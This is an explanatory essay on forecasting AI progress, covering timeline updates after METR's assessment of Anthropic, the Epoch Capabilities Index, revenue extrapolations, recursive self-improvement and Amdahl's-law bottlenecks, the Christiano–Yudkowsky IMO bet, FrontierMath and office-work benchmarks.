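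In August 2026 the project added two methods that don't need a time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer the one that extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers; the other uses revenue. Their dates became only slightly earlier. The large revision came in November, after METR had spent about two and a half months examining internal data at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

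Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% even in the version of their model by Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group. The group now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human team in the world without AI. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of reaching it before 2029 at 50%.

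They reached this date in several ways. Extrapolating AI's judgement about which research to pursue gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty. The date is late 2027 based on Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated, and mid 2028 based on employees' own reports of how much AI helps them. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of these methods depend on figures from the same company over the same few months. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

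A numerical forecast let the project discover within three months that its model had been badly wrong, which is the purpose of measured targets. But while anyone can repeat the calculation that starts from 1.7, the public has to trust METR and Anthropic for the 1.7 itself, the measurement that caused the revision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Infobae, METR also cautions that the underlying index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

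### Putting benchmarks on one scale

The ECI doesn't depend on timing people or on any single collection of tasks. It gives each model a capability score *C* and each benchmark a difficulty score *D* in the same units, using an approach that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When *C* equals *D*, the model should score 50%.

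Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to put those benchmarks on the same scale. If *a* is 0.1 for two benchmarks, and a model scores 50% on the first and 27% on the second, then the second is 10 points harder. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities and difficulties together to match the known results as closely as possible.

At the current rate of about 15 points a year, models should reach any given score on the harder benchmark about eight months after reaching it on the easier one. This assumes that scores on both rise equally sharply. The forecast date also depends on the score chosen. With *a* at 0.1, going from 50% to 90% on the same benchmark takes 22 points, or almost 18 months, and with *a* at 0.05 it takes twice as long. A forecaster who says only that AI will "solve" a benchmark could therefore mean any of several scores that models would reach a year or more apart.

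A single score also hides differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. The six-point gap between the two fields equals about five months of progress at the current rate. Claude Fable 5.1 scores lower than GPT-6 Astra overall but higher on software engineering, at 167, so someone forecasting the automation of programming would choose a different leader.

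The recent trend may not apply equally to all kinds of work. When Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated, it found an acceleration on three measures, which were mostly about programming and mathematics. Companies have concentrated on these fields, and a computer can check many of the answers, which makes training easier. The ECI can therefore give a well-supported date for a score of 180 without showing how well such a model would manage a research group.

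### How far can revenue growth be extended?

Revenue has the advantage of depending on whether customers find AI useful enough to pay for, whatever the tasks are, rather than on a test. It is also obviously connected to the economy, so a forecaster can try to extend the revenue trend to the automation of work.

Extrapolations of AI revenue have given very different dates. In 2025 the forecaster Ege Erdil extrapolated it to the point where remote work is automated, and estimated that this was decades away. A year later Wiblin noted that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $47 billion in May 2026, after growing for five and a half months at a rate that would multiply it by 85 in a year. At that rate, it would match world output in early 2028. Remote work is only part of world output, so the later extrapolation reaches a much higher level decades sooner.

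Wiblin doesn't expect this to happen and uses the figure to show how extreme the growth has been. If world output is about $120 trillion, it is roughly 2,550 times $47 billion, so reaching it would take about 11.3 doublings. The date depends on how quickly those doublings happen.

| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Date at which revenue equals world output |
|---|---|---|
| 85-fold (Anthropic, 5.5 months of data) | 1.9 months | early 2028 |
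| 8-fold (Anthropic and OpenAI together, six months of data) | 4 months | early 2030 |
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | mid 2033 |
| 2-fold | 12 months | 2037 |
| 1.4-fold | 25 months | 2049 |

The first two rows use rates that Wiblin reports for roughly the same half-year, yet their dates are two years apart. The last three use invented rates, each of which would be exceptionally fast growth in most industries. All five dates are arithmetic extrapolations that make no allowance for limits on growth.

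The supply of computing power limits how long Anthropic's revenue can keep growing 85-fold a year. Wiblin estimates that the world's computing capacity triples each year. If Anthropic's share of it stayed the same, the company would have to earn about 28 times as much from each unit of computing power as it did the year before. It could take a larger share, charge more or run its models more efficiently, but these changes could not make up a 28-fold gap every year for long. A company also could not sell the whole world's output unless it first bought most of it from others.

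An error in the growth rate also matters more the further one extends the trend. If one person expects revenue to double every three months and another expects it to double every six, they disagree by three months about the next doubling, but by almost three years over 11.3 doublings. The same is true of time horizons and the ECI, although forecasters usually extend those trends over a shorter distance. A forecaster using revenue could start by predicting when it will next double. Within months she would know whether her growth rate was roughly right, even if the automation of remote work was still many doublings away.

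## Do later milestones follow faster once AI does AI research?

Two people can agree that AI research parity will arrive in 2030 and still disagree by decades about when AI will master the last task. If research speeds up enormously around parity, AI might master the last task by 2032, and the choice between the two milestones would hardly matter. If research speeds up only a little, or if the last task needs something that faster research can't supply, AI might not master it until 2060.

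### The feedback loop

People often call the process behind the first possibility *recursive self-improvement*. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) criticizes inconsistent use of the term, which some apply to any feedback from AI to AI research and others only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask the narrower question of whether AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. They call such acceleration self-sustaining.

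In a basic model of AI research, people and AI together produce better algorithms. These make the next AI more capable, and that AI helps improve the algorithms further. Meanwhile, ideas become harder to find because researchers have already used the easy ones.

Let *S* be software efficiency, which doubles when it takes half as much computing power to train a model of given ability. Suppose that a 1% rise in *S* changes the amount of improvement researchers make each month in two ways. It adds *a*% directly, where a low *a* means that past discoveries make new ones harder to find, and another *c*% by making AI a better researcher. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

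*a* + *c* > 1

The threshold is 1 because *S* grows at a steady percentage rate only if monthly improvement rises in proportion to *S*. Economists have found values of *a* well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, so the outcome depends largely on *c*.

If *a* is 0.4 and AI gives no help, doubling *S* raises monthly improvement by only 32%, so the growth rate falls by a third. The table adds different amounts of help from AI to this case, assuming that the first doubling of *S* takes six months and that a later milestone is ten doublings away.

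| *c* | Change in doubling time with each doubling | Wait for the later milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 15% longer | 10.1 years |
| 0.6 | none | 5.0 years |
| 0.8 | 13% shorter | 2.9 years |

AI contributes to the research in all three rows, so we can't tell whether later milestones will follow quickly just from the fact that AI now helps to build AI.

The AI Futures Project's model has a setting for how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. Around the end of 2025, changing this setting alone could move the model's forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. One project member got 2035 when he assumed a constant doubling time and used his own values for everything else. Forecasters have little data to help them choose the setting, since each doubling adds only one observation.

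### Davidson's estimate of the wait

Before today's coding agents existed, Tom Davidson tried to calculate the time between an early and a late milestone in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). The early milestone was AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and the late one was AI that could readily automate 100%. "Readily" meant that automation would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year.

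His best guess was that the harder milestone would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, with anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. A simple calculation, in which effective compute grew about threefold a year, gave a wait of 8 years. His fuller model of human investment included more obstacles and gave 12 years. Letting AI automate part of the research and the wider economy cut that to 5 years. When he ran the model many times with different assumptions, the median was about 3 years, partly because some runs made AI research easier to automate than other work.

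The feedback loop more than halves the wait in his best-guess case, but the waits still vary widely across his runs. A tenth took less than 0.8 years and a tenth took more than 12.5. Much of this variation comes from uncertainty about how much harder the last tasks are than the first fifth. At his average pace, before any acceleration, closing a 10-fold gap in difficulty takes 2 years and closing a 100-million-fold gap takes 16.

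Davidson also found a longer median wait for tasks in software and hardware research (4.3 years) than for tasks in the general economy (2.9 years). The wait is longer because AI in his model reaches the 20% mark earlier in research, not because research is harder to automate. By the time AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks, it is often already doing most of the research. An early threshold can therefore be followed by a long wait even when progress is accelerating.

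### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop with recent data. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year, so 1% more research effort eventually yields about 1% more efficiency. They also estimate how much the ECI rises when a developer uses more effective compute. These figures imply that acceleration is self-sustaining if each extra ECI point makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

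Staff surveyed for Anthropic's document on Claude Mythos Preview reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. The ECI rose 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when AI's effect on programmers was not clearly above zero, to Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, less than the 15% needed to meet the condition. At 15% per point, research productivity would have risen roughly tenfold over the whole period.

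Nine per cent per point is probably too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be about 4% per point. Researchers' time is also only one input to research. If it accounts for a third of research costs, making it four times as productive multiplies total research effort by about 1.6, or 3% per point.

But the 15% could also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate of algorithmic progress, tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research inputs still tripled, each unit of effort achieves about twice as much, and the required gain falls to around 7%. Anthropic's self-reported 9% would then be enough. The calculation can't settle much because its answer depends on this disputed input, and Cunningham and colleagues call it very rough. They do expect the gain per point to rise, since going from GPT-4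 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

Even a loop below the threshold brings later milestones closer. At 9% per point, the loop would have about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself. If companies kept adding people and chips, every 1% of software progress from those additions would eventually lead to another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. This would make progress much faster, though not self-sustaining.

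### The slowest task

The main argument against a strong loop is that research consists of different kinds of work, and more of one can't fully replace another. If a project has ten equally long parts and AI makes nine of them instant, the tenth still limits the project to ten times its old speed. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

The same arithmetic affects when AI reaches parity. Suppose AI does nine of the ten parts 100 times as fast as people but takes ten times as long as people on the last one. AIs alone then take about as long as people alone to finish the whole project, so AI has just reached parity. But a team in which people do the last part and AIs do the rest is already nine times as fast as people alone. If AI couldn't do the last part at all, it wouldn't even reach adequacy, but the mixed team would be just as fast.

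Much of the acceleration could come before parity, and a single task that is hard to automate could determine when parity arrives. This makes the research threshold look more like a hardest-task milestone than its definition suggests. But AI only has to become passable at that task to reach the research threshold, whereas a true hardest-task milestone requires AI to do it better than people.

Economists have studied the same problem in the whole economy. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) describes tasks as "weak links" because output is finite unless every task can be done in unlimited amounts. The paper estimates that 87% of the growth in American productivity from 1950 to 2023 would have disappeared if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, even with continued improvement in the machines they already used. Better machines for the same tasks soon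 stop helping, and growth continues because firms automate new tasks.

Jones and Tonetti then project this into the future, including the automation of research. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until incomes become infinite around 2060, which happens only when the last weak links are gone. Their paper is a preliminary draft, and they used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms automated each year, a step they call heroic.

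Jones's *AI and Our Economic Future* gives a simpler reason for caution, which is that we each have about 100 million times as many transistors on our desks as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. It also expects automation to happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. The disagreement is more about when AI takes over the weak links than about whether they matter.

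How much they matter depends on how well one kind of work can make up for another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, a project needs every task in fixed proportions. As σ approaches 1, doing a lot of one task increasingly compensates for a shortage of another. If AI makes nine tenths of the tasks unlimited and people move to the rest, the greatest possible increase in output is

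10^(1/(1 − σ))

The speed-up is tenfold at σ = 0, a hundredfold at σ = 0.5 and 100,000-fold at σ = 0.8. Someone can therefore accept that the slowest task limits research and still expect an enormous speed-up. The disagreement is about the value of σ, which nobody has measured well for AI research.

### Amdahl's law and AI 2027

In 2025 a critical post, *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, applied this argument to the AI 2027 scenario. It lists how long the forecasters thought each stage would take with people alone and no extra computing power, and how much they expected AI to speed it up. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these estimates, using the speed-up at the start of each stage, although in the scenario the speed-up keeps rising.

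| Stage | Years with people alone | Speed-up from AI | Years with that speed-up | Years if AI can't speed research up more than tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 | 5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence in every cognitive task | 95 | 250 | 0.4 | 9.5 |
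| Total | 117.4 | | 1.8 | 12.1 |

With the scenario's speed-ups, more than a century of research takes less than two years. If the speed-up is capped at tenfold, the first wait doesn't change, but the last grows from about five months to more than nine years. A bottleneck that hardly affects the early research milestones can therefore delay the last task by most of a decade.

The AI 2027 forecasters had anticipated the objection and argued that AI could more than double the pace of research by choosing better experiments, even if it didn't run them any faster. The critic answered that research involves many other activities, such as collecting data and designing evaluations, and that choosing better experiments can't compensate for all of them. This is the same dispute as the one about σ.

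Greenblatt replied differently, and one of the scenario's forecasters endorsed his argument. He pointed out that a superhuman AI researcher must by definition be better than people at whatever would otherwise hold research back, so no human bottleneck can remain once it exists. The critic conceded this in *Updates from comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. But AI may take longer to reach a milestone that requires it to be good at the most awkward part of research.

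Lifland likewise argued that months-long programming projects involve vague goals and intermediate steps that are hard to check, so AI that masters them will already have many of the skills it needs for other work. The critic took this to mean that a superhuman coder would have to be close to AGI. If so, the two milestones would be close together even without any acceleration, because the first would come late. A forecaster who expects a short wait between two milestones should say whether she expects the second to come early or the first to come late.

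One commenter tried to make the large speed-ups more intuitive by reversing them. An AI company with OpenAI's chips but only 300 mediocre researchers, who think and write code at a hundredth of normal speed, would surely progress far more slowly than OpenAI. The commenter argued that a vast number of brilliant, very fast researchers should therefore progress far more quickly. The critic found this helpful but still worried about activities that involve neither thinking nor coding. The symmetry may also fail because chips sit idle when researchers are scarce but are all in use once researchers are plentiful.

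### When researchers are free and chips aren't

Even AI that matches people at everything needs computers to test its ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. If experiments take months and AI can't run more of them, a million extra researchers will spend most of their time waiting for results.

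Better researchers might speed up progress by learning more from each experiment. One commenter on AI 2027 guessed that AI with excellent judgement could make a fixed amount of computing power over 100 times as useful. The commenter reasoned that the best employee at an AI company uses chips perhaps ten times as well as the median employee, so AI that was two such gaps ahead of the best employee would use them 100 times as well. This guess extrapolates well beyond anything people have observed. One attempt to measure how far research staff can substitute for computing power used changes in their relative prices, but its results were inconclusive.

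Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to calculate how much a more capable model adds to research, which shows how much chips could matter. A company can get more AI research either from a better model or from more copies of the old one. Data from 2023 suggest that a one-point gain in ECI is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more copies. The gain to research as a whole is that figure multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. To reach the 15% threshold, the company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running them, and fit its experiments into what was left. By this calculation the threshold is hard to reach, though the data are old and the newest models may be worth many more copies of their predecessors.

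OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart of the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents, which rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. At that rate, spending over 250 working days would be $150,000. He guesses that the steepest rise began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart measures only what OpenAI spends on AI research assistance, and the return on that spending could be falling.

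METR found such a fall when it had agents speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that a 1% improvement takes people roughly 16 hours, or $2,500 of work, though METR stresses that this is very uncertain. METR let each of the six AI models it tested spend up to $10,000. They found some improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples and can't reach the rest. Running the same robot for longer soon stops helping, but a taller robot might reach higher apples. So the result shows that more copies of early 2026 models add little on this task, but not how much a better model would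 add.

A shortage of chips could also weaken the link between better algorithms and better AI. Some of the most valuable algorithmic advances have helped only very large training runs. If that is generally true, AI might invent algorithms that bring no benefit until more computing power is available. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have developed such algorithms precisely because they expected to have more chips each year. AI working with a fixed supply would have a reason to look for different ones. More capable AI also earns more revenue, which buys more chips, although this loop is slower than a software-only loop.

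### Fast progress in one field

The acceleration could also be limited to some abilities. The loop requires AI to get better at improving algorithms, which computers can often test automatically, but not at running a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration in easily checked work, such as software and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than a general one. In that case, AI could reach parity in research early while the last task stayed about as far away as before.

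The speedup could be narrow even within AI research. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Making that one 100 times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed by slightly less than half. Progress would be rapid at first, then slow down until AI could improve the other process too. A forecaster who saw only the rapid phase would expect the remaining milestones much too soon.

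Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence, contrary to what he describes as the usual expectation that superintelligence in every field will follow shortly after AI automates its own research. He reasons that nobody can become good at solving problems without a supply of them, and that the only adequate supply is slow, expensive work in the real world. AI would therefore have to work in hospitals and on building sites to master what people do there. The strongest counterargument is that automated research might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, so that a short period of practice would be enough. Cotra expects this. But it is also one of the discoveries that today's narrow progress is least likely to produce directly, because it depends more on new ideas than on optimisation.

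### The evidence from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues cite two figures from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that support a strong effect but also some caution. The amount of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The first figure measures code output rather than research progress, and the second shows judgement improving much more slowly than code output grew.

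METR later found that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in pace. This is better evidence because it concerns progress itself. The AI Futures Project used the finding to calculate that progress was 1.7 times faster than it would have been without AI. If half of all progress comes from more computing power, AI must have made software research about 2.4 times as fast.

That is a large effect, but a single measurement of the pace can't show whether it is self-sustaining. At 15 points a year, the ECI would have risen by about 25 points between February 2025 and October 2026. Assuming that software progress rises in proportion to research effort, the gain is under 4% per point if it was spread over all those points. If it all came with the last six, it is about 16% per point, which is roughly the threshold for a self-sustaining effect. Every later wait is halved if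 progress stays twice as fast, but later waits shorten much more if progress keeps accelerating.

Greenblatt thinks that doubling times are already shrinking on easily checked software tasks. Naam objects that models do far worse on companies' real research tasks than the popular indices imply. Both could be right if the acceleration is limited to some kinds of task, and the models' weak results on the judgement tasks in METR's November tests are consistent with this. For now there is fairly good reason to expect shorter waits between milestones in programming and the more routine parts of AI research. The case for a short wait between research parity and the last task depends much more on predictions about what AI will discover.

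METR identifies the effect of more capable AI on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link in the loop. An AI company could measure this effect by randomly assigning research teams either its newest model or the previous one, giving every team the same number of chips, and comparing their progress on complete projects. If each ECI point raised research output by 3%, the loop would be weak. If the gain passed 15% and kept rising with each new model, the later research milestones would probably follow quickly. The company would need to include projects whose results are hard to check, or it would learn only about the narrow kind of progress.

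Such experiments are expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest getting part of the answer more cheaply by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If managers say that twice the researchers would barely help without more chips, millions of free AI researchers may not help much either. Companies could also publish what share of their research budgets they spend on people, on experiments and on running AI, which outsiders currently have to guess.

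## Are the tasks people find hardest the last that AI learns?

Anyone who forecasts when AI will master the last task has to guess which task that will be, and the natural guess is the one people find hardest. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys seem to have reasoned this way when they gave later dates for surgery and AI research than for any of the shorter tasks on the list. If AI learns tasks in roughly the order of human difficulty, forecasters can use the hardest tasks it has mastered to estimate what remains. But if the order is different, AI may do things that only a handful of people can do while it fails at things most adults manage, and its most impressive successes would be a poor guide to when it will master the last task.

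Mathematics provides a well-documented test, because two forecasters set both a threshold and a hardest-task target for the same contest years in advance.

### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems over two days. Each problem requires a full proof and is worth seven points, and problem 6 is usually the hardest. In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how abruptly AI would advance, looked for a question on which their predictions differed and found one in the IMO. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their positions.

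Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) could win a gold medal, under set time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. A gold medal is a capability threshold, since the points can come from any of the problems. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that "an AI built before the IMO is able to solve the single hardest problem" in one of those years. Yudkowsky gave no figure for the hardest problem.

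Christiano fixed in advance which problem would count as the hardest. It would be problem 6 by default, but problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things). This rule departs a little from the human ranking of difficulty, because he expected geometry to be easier for programs than for students.

Readers of the post disagreed about which target was harder for a machine. One thought AI was more likely to solve the "hardest" problem than to win gold, because a problem that defeats most students can still have a mechanical solution. For example, a program that can rewrite expressions as sums of squares can prove problem 3 of the 2005 contest in one line. Another reader, who had served on the jury of a harder contest, argued the opposite. This reader thought a specialised program might score 35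 points on the 2015 paper from geometry, equations and one easy problem without being anywhere near able to solve problem 6.

The problems hardest for people were not the same as those hardest for AI in 2024, when Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems. According to the company's announcement, they solved problem 6, which only five students had solved, but neither of the two combinatorics problems, 3 and 5. Far more students had solved problem 5 than problem 6. Problem 3 was the hardest of the year under Christiano's rule, so his second target was still unmet.

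AI reached gold in 2025, the last year of the bet. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its model had solved five problems for 35 points out of 42. That was the minimum score for gold that year. OpenAI also claimed gold. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. Both companies' models failed on problem 6. The former juror got the score exactly right but had imagined a specialised solver, whereas OpenAI's model was a general one that wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

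Even this target was open to dispute. In the discussion of *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market on the same question, Christiano noted that people were confusing AI that existed before the 2025 contest with AI that existed by the end of 2025. The market eventually resolved yes, and he confirmed the result.

He had said beforehand that if he lost the bet because an AI won gold, he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. Those are large changes for a result in school mathematics, especially since he also called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He thought bronze or silver would justify no such changes, so he expected gold to be informative because it was hard. Whether that was reasonable depends on whether problems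 that are hard for students are hard for AI in the same way.

### Did the organisers confirm the perfect scores?

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), announced that their AI systems had scored 42 out of 42 at the maths Olympiad. Only seven of the 666 students got full marks. Xiaohongshu's model was the lightest of the three in its family, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026).

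The organisers don't seem to have publicly confirmed the scores. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) cites Xiaohongshu for the claims that the companies received the problems after the students had finished, that the rules banned human help, and that the organisers graded the answers. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026), also citing the company, adds that the contest committee arranged this grading separately from the students' contest. Neither article quotes an organiser. The headlines the IMO (2026) posted just after the contest are about the closing ceremony and the former contestants who won Fields Medals. In 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind published a statement from the IMO's president confirming its score.

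The investor Deedy Das also gave the 2026 problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported full marks for all four. Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) notes that AI agents graded those answers. Each of these results is weaker evidence than an official mark. Still, AI probably solved the hardest problem in 2026, because otherwise the results for all six systems, each from a different company, would have to be wrong.

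Official grading also has limits. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the IMO's president said in 2025 that the organisation "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing power a company used or whether people helped. In *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, one of the graders recalls company representatives carrying laptops around the closing party and asking for marks on the spot, which skipped the discussions coordinators use to keep their marks consistent. Companies may also let a model produce many solutions and submit only the best. This would make a comparison with students unfair, but it matters less to a forecaster, because the number of attempts doesn't affect whether a proof of the hardest problem is correct.

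AI probably went from gold to full marks at the IMO in a year, so it solved the hardest problems soon after reaching the gold threshold. The 2026 exam doesn't look much easier than the 2025 one, since the minimum for gold fell from 35 points to 29, although two more students got full marks.

### A set of problems built to be hard

AI also improved quickly on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test Epoch AI built to be much harder than the IMO, which is a contest for teenagers. When the tier launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model scored about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated about 14 months after its launch.

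The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set of 43 problems, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The update addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems across all tiers. Faulty problems can lower scores, because a model gets no credit for the right answer if the official one is wrong. But they can't explain much of the rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the whole set would have been about 9% on the sound problems, which still leaves a rise from 9% to nearly 100% in 14 months.

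Nobody could have predicted that speed from how hard people find the problems. The more likely explanation is that computers can check many of the answers, so developers can let a model make a huge number of attempts and reinforce whatever worked.

AI also has different strengths from people. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about distances between points in the plane. Wiblin reports mathematicians' explanations of why no person had done so: most believed the conjecture and so spent little time trying to refute it, and the proof needed a technique from a distant branch of mathematics that few people working on the problem were likely to know. These obstacles were smaller for a model that had broad knowledge and could keep working through dead ends.

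### A theorem before a birthday party

In January 2026 Cotra made ten forecasts about what AI could do by the end of the year. In each of five fields, she chose one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing and a harder one she gave about a 20% chance. She scored the forecasts in August, in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with a lot of help from two AI models.

| Field | Easier task (about 80%) | By mid-August | Harder task (about 20%) | By mid-August |
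|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done, but possible by December |
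| Designing games | Make a simple visual novel with two hours of play | Probably done | Make a very good text adventure with ten hours of play | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 IMO | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra had given AI about the same chance of organising the birthday party as of solving the hardest Olympiad problem, though millions of parents organise such parties and very few people could solve the problem. By August AI had clearly solved the problem, but she couldn't find a documented case of AI organising the party. Her two AI assistants disagreed about whether it had happened without anyone publishing it, one judging it likely and the other unlikely.

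The lack of an example doesn't prove that AI can't do a task. Cotra suggests that AI might be able to plan the child's birthday party if somebody put in more effort and money than the party is worth. That explanation is much weaker for the wedding, because plenty of people would pay for an automated wedding planner. She is confident that she would have heard of the first wedding that AI planned from start to finish, and she expects poor reliability and judgement to cause real trouble in a project of that size.

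AI's progress in mathematics was well ahead of her predictions. AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof checkers had verified them. Whether AI has met the journal paper forecast is unclear because several people told her that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper alone, though she thinks AI has beaten the forecast in spirit. So even within one piece of mathematical work, AI may have managed the part that people find hardest before the part they find tedious.

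She judges logistics and video to be roughly on track and both kinds of game a bit ahead. Overall, she thinks AI is reaching the tasks 30% to 50% faster than she predicted. A rough check supports the lower end of that range. Her probabilities imply about five successes by the end of December, or three by mid-August at a steady pace. AI had four successes by then, counting the visual novel and the mathematics paper.

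She chose the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and she warns in a footnote to her scores that this makes them disproportionately easy for AI. Any list of predictions that people can grade has this problem to some degree, because forecasters leave out tasks whose success is hard to define, and those may be the ones AI learns last. If so, progress on the list will make the last task look closer than it is.

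### Office work, a café and a shop

Two benchmarks for office work gave very different results in 2026. For OpenAI's GDPval, people with at least 14 years' experience designed well-specified computer tasks from 44 professions. Wiblin reports that when OpenAI released it in September 2025, the best models beat the human answers about 40% of the time. By July 2026, graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. AA-Briefcase, which came out around then, gives a model a month's worth of work in areas such as product management, with thousands of disorganised files and stakeholders who want different things. Claude Fable 5 led on this benchmark too, but Wiblin reports that it fully completed only about 3% of the tasks.

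OpenAI originally used human graders for GDPval, but the recent graders were AIs. Wiblin suspects that a human panel would rate the models lower. He is still confident that the models have improved a lot, because less than a year earlier the AI graders preferred the human answers.

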